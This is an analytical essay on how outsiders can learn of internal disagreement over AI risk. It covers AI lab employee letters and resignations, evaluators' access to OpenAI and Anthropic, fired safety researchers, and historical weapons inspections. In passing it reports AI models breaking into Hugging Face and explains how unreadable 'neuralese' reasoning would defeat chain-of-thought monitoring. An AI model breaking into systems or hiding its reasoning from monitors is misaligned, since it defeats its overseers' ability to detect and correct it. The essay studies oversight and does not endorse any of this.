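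The letter's wording mattered as well. It asked for the means to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". When a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Leo Gao was the only current OpenAI employee among its early signers. Nine months later, more than 300 OpenAI employees signed the much milder letter.

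Almost a quarter of the signers, 267 people, hid their names, which is odd because their own chief executives might share the view they signed. Some may have signed before they knew that their employer approved. Others may have wanted to avoid online abuse, or worried about a visa or a future employer. Employees with less welcome views have more reason to keep quiet.

The comments that 70 signers left on the first day are more revealing than the total number of signatures. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing down could do more harm than good if governments did it carelessly. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "objectively,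 an insane and suicidal thing to do". A monitor who only counted signatures would have seen that these four agreed on the need to prepare, but not that they disagreed about the danger and about slowing down.

The first day's list also includes Liguori and Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Both resigned within three months, for quite different reasons, but nothing in the list suggested that they would resign or that their reasons would differ.

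### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry because neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he criticised the companies' safety work as inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

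According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received his first equity, which makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he didn't name a release or decision he had opposed, so his account is less specific than Leike's complaint about computing power.

Several colleagues then supported Coxon in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

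Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in the same days Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Amodei followed with an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion reports that Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly agreed.

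### A cascade, changed minds or new attention?

To outsiders, these statements looked like a preference cascade. They could also have come from people who had recently changed their minds or were repeating old views to a much larger audience. What monitors had missed before September depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | What monitors had missed | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
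|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cascade | Views that staff were hiding | Colleagues spoke within days of Coxon | Many had already signed the July letter |
| Changed minds | Very little, because the views were new | Amodei said that recent months had convinced him | Researchers had given similar warnings for years |
| New attention | Views that were already public | Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier ones | Hubinger made a new claim about Anthropic's plans |

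Greater public attention explains the most. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 had about one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become more receptive because opposition to data centres had grown since early 2026. Noahpinion offers other possible reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face and an AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem. These explanations all concern the audience, so a warning could have spread more widely even if AI employees' beliefs had not changed.

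There was also a cascade among the audience. Lichtenberg cites Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence about the danger or about how many employees agree.

Some people did change their minds. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and gave the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI improving itself as reasons. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause, and he had signed the July letter, so his change of mind was not sudden.

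A cascade among employees probably played a smaller part. Hubinger had signed in July under his own name and had written publicly about the risks for years. His new statement, as a senior employee, was that the company lacked a concrete plan, and outsiders could use it to question Anthropic about its preparations. Marks and Benton may have spoken more freely because Hubinger had. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic employees who did the same were agreeing with their boss, so their statements are weaker evidence of what people had been hiding.

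More people resigned that autumn, though not all for the same reason. Liguori had doubts about racing to deploy AI, but she resigned mainly over military contracts. Counting her would overstate how many people left because they feared AI would escape human control.

### What anonymous surveys could add

An anonymous survey that asked the same employees the same questions before and after Coxon's post could have helped separate the three explanations. A shift in private opinion would have suggested that people had changed their minds. If private opinion had stayed the same while public statements multiplied, people had been hiding their views or nobody had been listening. No frontier AI developer is known to have published such a survey.

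The closest substitutes are surveys of different people or of too few people. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 2,700 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Noahpinion's summary, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Such fears were therefore common well before Coxon resigned, but most respondents didn't work at frontier developers.

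Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote a report for the US State Department in 2024, privately asked several technical staff at frontier developers to estimate the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" that year. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Gladstone warned that this informal sample was probably biased, and people who agree to talk to such a project may be more worried than their colleagues.

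Companies could easily provide better evidence of internal objections. In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used its Claude models and published the results. It could ask as many people whether they thought the last release was safe. The managers of the Chicago laboratory asked a question at least as sensitive in 1945, when they polled their scientists on using the atomic bomb.

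Employees may not trust their employer to keep a survey anonymous, but statisticians can address this with a method called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an objection, but the total still gives an estimate of the share of objectors. If 60 percent of 1,000 employees answer "yes" to "Did you think the last release was unsafe?", about 500 of those answers came from people who got heads. The other 100 came from the 500 or so who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of the staff object. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise, and chance alone could easily move it by about 6 percentage points either way.

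## Do evaluators and inspectors with inside access learn of disagreements?

Letters and resignations reach outsiders only when an employee chooses to speak. Third-party evaluators are independent bodies that an AI developer lets in to test its models or examine its safety practices. They can read internal records and question people who would never have come forward, and they may hear things in conversation that nobody would write down.

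In autumn 2026 METR, a California nonprofit, used this kind of access to study how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR also used informal Slack polls of employees, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. An evaluator could ask the same people whether they thought the last release was safe, and so learn how much support each side of a dispute had, which outsiders rarely know.

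Evaluators usually come to study models, though, and may have no mandate to ask about internal disagreements. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two people from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation, so the dispute over the two OpenAI employees' earlier warnings about monitoring was outside their scope.

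### The terms of access

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of a company's 100 employees object to a release. An evaluator who interviews ten employees at random has about a 90 percent chance of meeting at least one objector. If the company instead provides a list of 30 people with only one objector, and the evaluator picks ten at random from it, the chance falls to 33 percent. If a manager sits in and the objector would then speak frankly only half the time, the chance of hearing the objection is about 17 percent. The evaluator may well leave believing that staff agree, even though nobody has lied.

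Companies have a legitimate reason to watch evaluators, who could carry one developer's secrets to another. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, describes talks in October 2026 about having company employees watch evaluators work. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both had an escort on site. An escort there to protect trade secrets also sees which employees talk to the evaluator and for how long.

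Even if an evaluator hears of a dispute, the public may not. When METR (2025) reviewed the safety tests for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. After a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In 2026, METR found weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic used to monitor their own AI agents.

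Evaluators also hold back for their own reasons. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs companies to give it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator with this concern has little reason to mention a staff disagreement that the technical findings don't require, and reporting it might also expose whoever described it. A report that mentions no disagreement is therefore weak evidence that staff agreed.

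### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Evaluators need employees who will answer their questions. In the Hugging Face investigation, the technical point of contact was Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's response to the hack. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026, about five weeks after METR and Redwood published their report.

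All three had publicly disagreed with the industry's direction. Wang had coined the word "pacing", which gave July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter its name. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent.

Korbak and Balesni were especially concerned with whether developers can monitor a model's reasoning. Many AI models reason in writing before they act, and developers search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of cheating or deception. A model can also reason in internal numbers that people can't read, which researchers call "neuralese". If developers adopt such designs, they lose one of their main ways of noticing that a model is misbehaving. Balesni had publicly supported a proposal for the whole industry to avoid neuralese. According to thezvi, Korbak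 had been one of the more outspoken people inside OpenAI about how hard it was to monitor its newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. The three then wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and Financial Express detail their accounts.

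| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | He believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared them, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
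| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive |

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It did not describe the breach. The company said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

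The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with all three requests. As thezvi points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so by Zlotnick's rule the statement is almost no evidence either way. OpenAI also said that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, itself included. This leaves open what it would do if a rival adopted a more capable design that nobody could monitor, which may be the real point of disagreement.

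Outsiders still can't establish what the further breach of trust was, what the rules were, or whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. According to the letter, people were still developing internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI calls its policies clear. Both could be right if the company had clear general rules but nobody had worked out how they applied to an evaluator working on site. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* notes that the three also deny leaking the information behind a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable designs, but outsiders can't check this.

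METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment, with good reason, since it owed OpenAI confidentiality and was negotiating for more access. OpenAI's written policies from that summer and the messages would clarify much of what is unclear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety, so a court might eventually obtain these records.

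OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that two of the three blame their contact with evaluators, whether or not that was the true reason. The letter asked the company to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess. Employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less in an interview, even to an evaluator the company has invited.

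### What evaluators have agreed since

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent evaluation but does not specify the details.

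The companies then negotiated over those details. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on similar risks. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo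 Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has published the most detail about its terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only staff OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
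| Publication | No company veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly question | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Two of OpenAI's conditions make it especially hard for Apollo to report a dispute. The evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An objector whom managers left off the list therefore can't talk to Apollo in confidence. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

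The other condition concerns what employees say in interviews. As thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For a technical claim, this may be a reasonable safeguard against error, since Apollo can often run a test. But if an engineer tells Apollo that half the team wanted to stop a training run, no test of the model could confirm it, and the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers might at least learn that information is missing.

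The other three agreements are also narrow. METR will first examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess some of OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of its models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, the task most likely to lead an evaluator to staff who think it is breaking them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams.

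OpenAI's staff had disagreed about this access too. Balesni later wrote that in his last week at the company he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Outsiders learned of this exchange only because Balesni had left, and they have only his account of it. OpenAI points out to critics that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

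In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans and that Apollo could ask for more access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Meinke could complain because Apollo had kept the right to speak about the limits of its work, while an OpenAI employee with the same complaint would have risked their job.

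METR has a better chance of learning about disputes at Anthropic, since staff there can approach it without having to get on a list first. It may also publish on the company's practices, which could include how managers handled an objection. But Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits, and disagreements over neuralese are about architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

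Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. Anthropic can also redact heavily. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said of METR's separate study of the company's progress, "We redacted a lot", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details could help others speed up.

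Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them. An AI company can decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator it finds too inquisitive.

### What proposed AI agreements say about people

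Governments that agreed to limit AI would face a harder version of this problem, because each would be inspecting a rival. Most proposals for checking compliance focus on computer chips and data centres, but several also rely on people. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined ten methods and grouped whistleblowers with satellites and customs records because none of these requires the suspected government's permission, whereas inspecting an AI developer does.

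In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely separate ways to verify an agreement, three of which, including whistleblower programmes, depend on personnel. They thought the approach promising but warned that much of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested, and that the checks would need safeguards against abuse. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for halting superintelligence development, argued that governments could often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. A draft treaty from the institute would let an international agency interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

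Interviews need no new hardware, so governments could start them sooner than most of the technical checks. The difficulty is protecting the people who talk. An engineer in a closed state would need a way to send inspectors messages that the security services could not read or trace. If the state found out, the engineer and any relatives it could punish instead would need asylum abroad.

These proposals are meant to catch breaches, so an engineer who thinks a permitted training run is reckless would have nothing to report under most of them. Similarly, whistleblower laws seldom protect an employee who objects to a lawful decision. Inspectors might still hear about such disputes in passing, and the history of weapons inspections gives some idea of how often.

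### Hussein Kamel and the Iraqi scientists

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to verify this. For four years, Iraq denied that it had made biological weapons. In July 1995, after inspectors showed that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

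On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government did not know what he would reveal, so it hurried to make its own disclosures first. It admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to a farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. Much of what the world learned as a result of Kamel's defection therefore came from the Iraqi government.

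Kamel told the inspectors in Amman on 22 August that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons on his orders after the war. The inspectors kept the interview secret until the transcript leaked in early 2003. In the meantime, American officials cited his defection as evidence of how much Iraq could hide. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that he had been largely right.

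The defection also exposed a split in the ruling family, but this was mainly Kamel's feud with Saddam's son Uday over power and money. Outsiders learned little about whether anyone had argued for giving up the weapons or telling the inspectors the truth. The government misleadingly claimed that Kamel had hidden the documents without its knowledge. An outsider who believed this would have mistaken an official policy of concealment for the work of one disloyal minister. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

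When inspections resumed in Iraq in November 2002, the Security Council gave inspectors nearly all the powers that a proposal for AI inspections might include. Under Resolution 1441, they could interview anyone they chose in private and take interviewees and their families out of the country. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the council in January 2003 that his team had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and that all had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at a government office. He suggested that they may have wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike.

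By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had agreed, seven of them in the previous week. Blix found the interviews useful but doubted that anyone could speak freely inside Iraq. He planned to request interviews abroad, but the invasion began less than two weeks later, before any of those had taken place.

More interviews might not have changed many minds. A scientist could have said that Iraq had no weapons either because it was true or because he was afraid, so officials who already suspected Iraq could dismiss the answer. According to James Risen's *State of War* (2006), the CIA tried to get around this in 2002 by persuading about 30 relatives of Iraqi scientists to ask the scientists privately about the weapons programmes. All the relatives reported that the work had stopped, but the agency did not pass this on to policymakers.

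Asylum can also encourage false reports. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The US government used his story in its case for war, and in 2011 he admitted that he had invented it. An AI agreement that offered asylum to whistleblowers would need a way to check their claims, preferably with records or a second witness.

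Outsiders learned the most about Iraq's leadership only after the 2003 invasion had overthrown it. The Iraq Survey Group questioned captured officials and reported in 2004 that Saddam had surprised his generals in December 2002 by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Some of the people inspectors might have interviewed that winter did not know whether Iraq had these weapons.

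### Vladimir Pasechnik and the Soviet laboratories

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western analysts suspected this, particularly after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they badly underestimated the programme's size. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He revealed that Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, was the cover for a huge weapons effort and had worked on turning plague into a weapon.

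Pasechnik had become unhappy with the work and wanted to do ordinary medical research. The British learned that one scientist had moral doubts, but not how many colleagues shared them or whether anyone in the Kremlin wanted to stop.

After Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, their experts visited four of the laboratories in January 1991. Their hosts evaded many questions. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that a junior researcher at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox. Senior managers then denied it. Kelly learned this because he could talk to someone the managers had not prepared. Under a rule like the one at OpenAI, he would have had to tell the managers before pursuing the conversation.

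Outsiders learned of a dispute over the future of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, only from its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek writes that he drafted a decree for Gorbachev in 1990 to end Biopreparat's weapons work. His superior, General Yuri Kalinin, added a paragraph telling the organisation to keep its factories ready to resume production, and Gorbachev signed the amended decree in May. Alibek has an obvious interest in appearing as the one who wanted to stop. If his account is right, British and American experts toured the laboratories eight months after the two men had fought over whether to shut the programme down, and no published account suggests that anyone told them about the dispute.

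## Can outsiders read disagreement over AI inside the Chinese and US governments?

Few foreigners can question Chinese officials privately about AI, so most outside analysts work from what the Communist Party publishes. Like the Kremlinologists, they ask who wrote a text, where it appeared and how it differs from earlier ones. A difference may reflect a dispute, but it may also reflect a division of labour, in which each ministry discusses its own job, or a line that the leaders have all agreed on. Two texts from autumn 2026 show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

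### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September he published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. He listed six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprinted. He wrote that hostile forces could use AI fakes to spread political rumours, and that AI was making cyberattacks and espionage easier. He also wrote that some countries were using their lead in AI to hold others back, that AI was developing faster than the law, and that it was changing warfare.

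*China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, described the essay as one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers. Some of its content was not new. In *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*, Jiang (2025) reports that Chen wrote for the regulator's magazine in September 2025, accusing other countries of suppressing China's cyber industry. Liu, in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, describes an even earlier article for the same magazine, in which Chen warned of "cognitive warfare" using AI. China holds a national cybersecurity week every September, so Chen may have been filling a regular slot.

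In 2026 he devoted the whole essay to AI and described two American products, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the start of a new stage in automated hacking. In April, technology had been only one of six kinds of threat he discussed in the party journal *Qiushi*, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

Outsiders disagreed about why Chen wrote the essay. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought Chen was drawing a red line before Chinese and American officials met to discuss AI safety later that month. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports Gao's view that Beijing was telling its own companies and foreign rivals that it would not trade political security for an international agreement. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings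 Institution saw a broader concern that China should move faster to find weaknesses in its own systems. Chen did not mention the American companies' calls for a slowdown, and Bloomberg found no sign that he had timed the essay to answer them.

The essay can't settle this, because a minister drawing a red line and a minister with a September deadline would both have written something like it. Its naming of American models fits Gao's reading slightly better, but Mythos had alarmed Beijing when it came out earlier in the year, so any security minister would probably have mentioned it.

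Nothing in the essay points clearly to a dispute. Chen began with Xi Jinping's statements on AI. He called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. His proposed remedies included more research on chips and software as well as closer monitoring, according to 联合早报's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. So the minister most likely to want control also asked for faster development. He stressed foreign enemies, but a head of counter-intelligence would do that whether or not his colleagues agreed with him. Chen was most likely stating an agreed policy with his own ministry's emphasis.

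### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

As The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) pointed out, Chen's essay did not mention human extinction. Two months later, the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The warning appeared on 16 November, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means AI improving itself faster and faster, but according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), some Chinese readers take the original words, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence.

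Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and on a more cautious reading, which jacquesthibs also gives, it expresses the journal's own view and does not announce a change of policy.

To see what was new, an analyst would line up earlier Chinese statements about losing control of AI.

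| Date | Where it appeared | What the writers said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework guided by the internet regulator | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence |
| After September 2025 | Expert commentary on the regulator's website | Loss of control could threaten human survival |
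| June 2026 | *Red Flag Manuscripts*, *Qiushi*'s sister journal | AI is a tool with no consciousness of its own |
| July 2026 | *Qiushi*'s website | More and more people see loss of control as a real risk |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival |

The regulator's documents, which CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* summarises, already contained nearly all of the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second framework as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers saw the risks. Sheehan's point about the outlet is therefore the important one. Specialists had written about the worry for two years, and it had now reached *Qiushi*, the journal in which the party explains its thinking and which officials all over the country are supposed to study.

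In June, the scholar Yang Jianlei wrote in 红旗文稿 (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026) that AI was neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and that such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face in July, and Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) responded on *Qiushi*'s website by taking the danger seriously while blaming America's light regulation. The two journals may have printed different things because events between June and November changed people's minds, rather than because people disagreed. Yang was also one of three scholars invited to give their own views, so his article is weak evidence of what any leader thought.

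Xi's own formula reveals little about disagreement. At a conference on 17 July he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) explained that stability without speed was stagnation, and speed without stability was recklessness. An official who wants stricter testing can quote the part about stability, and one who wants more data centres can quote the part about speed. Leaders would use such a formula whether they had settled on a balance or were still arguing. An analyst would learn more if either speed or stability began to disappear from speeches.

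The November text is probably a sign that the agreed line is shifting toward greater concern. If senior officials start to repeat its language, or regulators write it into binding rules, Sheehan's reading will look stronger. Less than three weeks after the text appeared, it was too early to tell.

### Control, speed and the ministries

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (September 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, tried to attribute an interest in control to some Chinese ministries and an interest in speed to others. The idea makes sense, since an internet regulator has to answer for harmful content and an economic planner for slow growth.

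Several documents do not fit any such matching of agencies to positions. In a joint policy issued in May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry told developers of AI agents to guard against "operational loss of control". In July the industry ministry warned of security risks in versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chen's essay shows that his ministry wants faster research on chips.

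A bigger difficulty is that a division of labour would look much the same as a dispute. Even if every minister agreed, the regulator would talk mostly about risks and the planner mostly about growth. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, an official at the regulator, listed five kinds of AI risk on 1 September at a press conference to launch cybersecurity week, where nobody would expect her to talk about growth. An analyst can infer from job titles who is likely to speak on a subject, but not who opposes whom.

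Changes between drafts are better evidence. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published a draft rule that would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of the data they used to train generative AI. It issued the final rule in July with six other agencies. That version only required companies to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems they did not offer to the public. Somebody had evidently objected, and outsiders could compare the two versions to see what the objections were about, but not whether companies, academics or other ministries had pushed hardest. Still, the draft was open for comment, so outsiders knew about the issue while the rule could still change.

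### Old cautions and a machine that reads the *People's Daily*

Alice Miller, who analysed Chinese media for the US government before joining Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in *The Trouble with Factions* (2015) that a shared home province or early career is poor evidence that two leaders are allies. Cold War analysts made this mistake with two officials from Omsk. Because the Chinese Communist Party forbids factions, their members have good reason to hide them. In a farewell essay in 2018, Miller defended the slow reading of official media against a growing taste for rumours about leaders' private lives.

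Reading the party press closely is slow but still has uses. On 11 March 2026 the *People's Daily* put the funeral of the party elder Song Ping on its front page. Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026) reports that Xi and the rest of the top leadership attended, and that the former leader Hu Jintao sent a wreath. A reader could check who was present and in what order the paper named them, but could not learn from this what any of them thought about AI.

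Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong tried to automate part of the work in *Reading China* (2018). They wanted to detect changes in policy from the newspaper's own sense of what mattered:

1. Take about five years of *People's Daily* articles and train a model to predict which ones the editors put on the front page.
2. Measure how well it predicts other articles from the same period.
3. Try it on articles from the following three months.
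4. Treat a large change in its accuracy as a sign that the editors' priorities have shifted.

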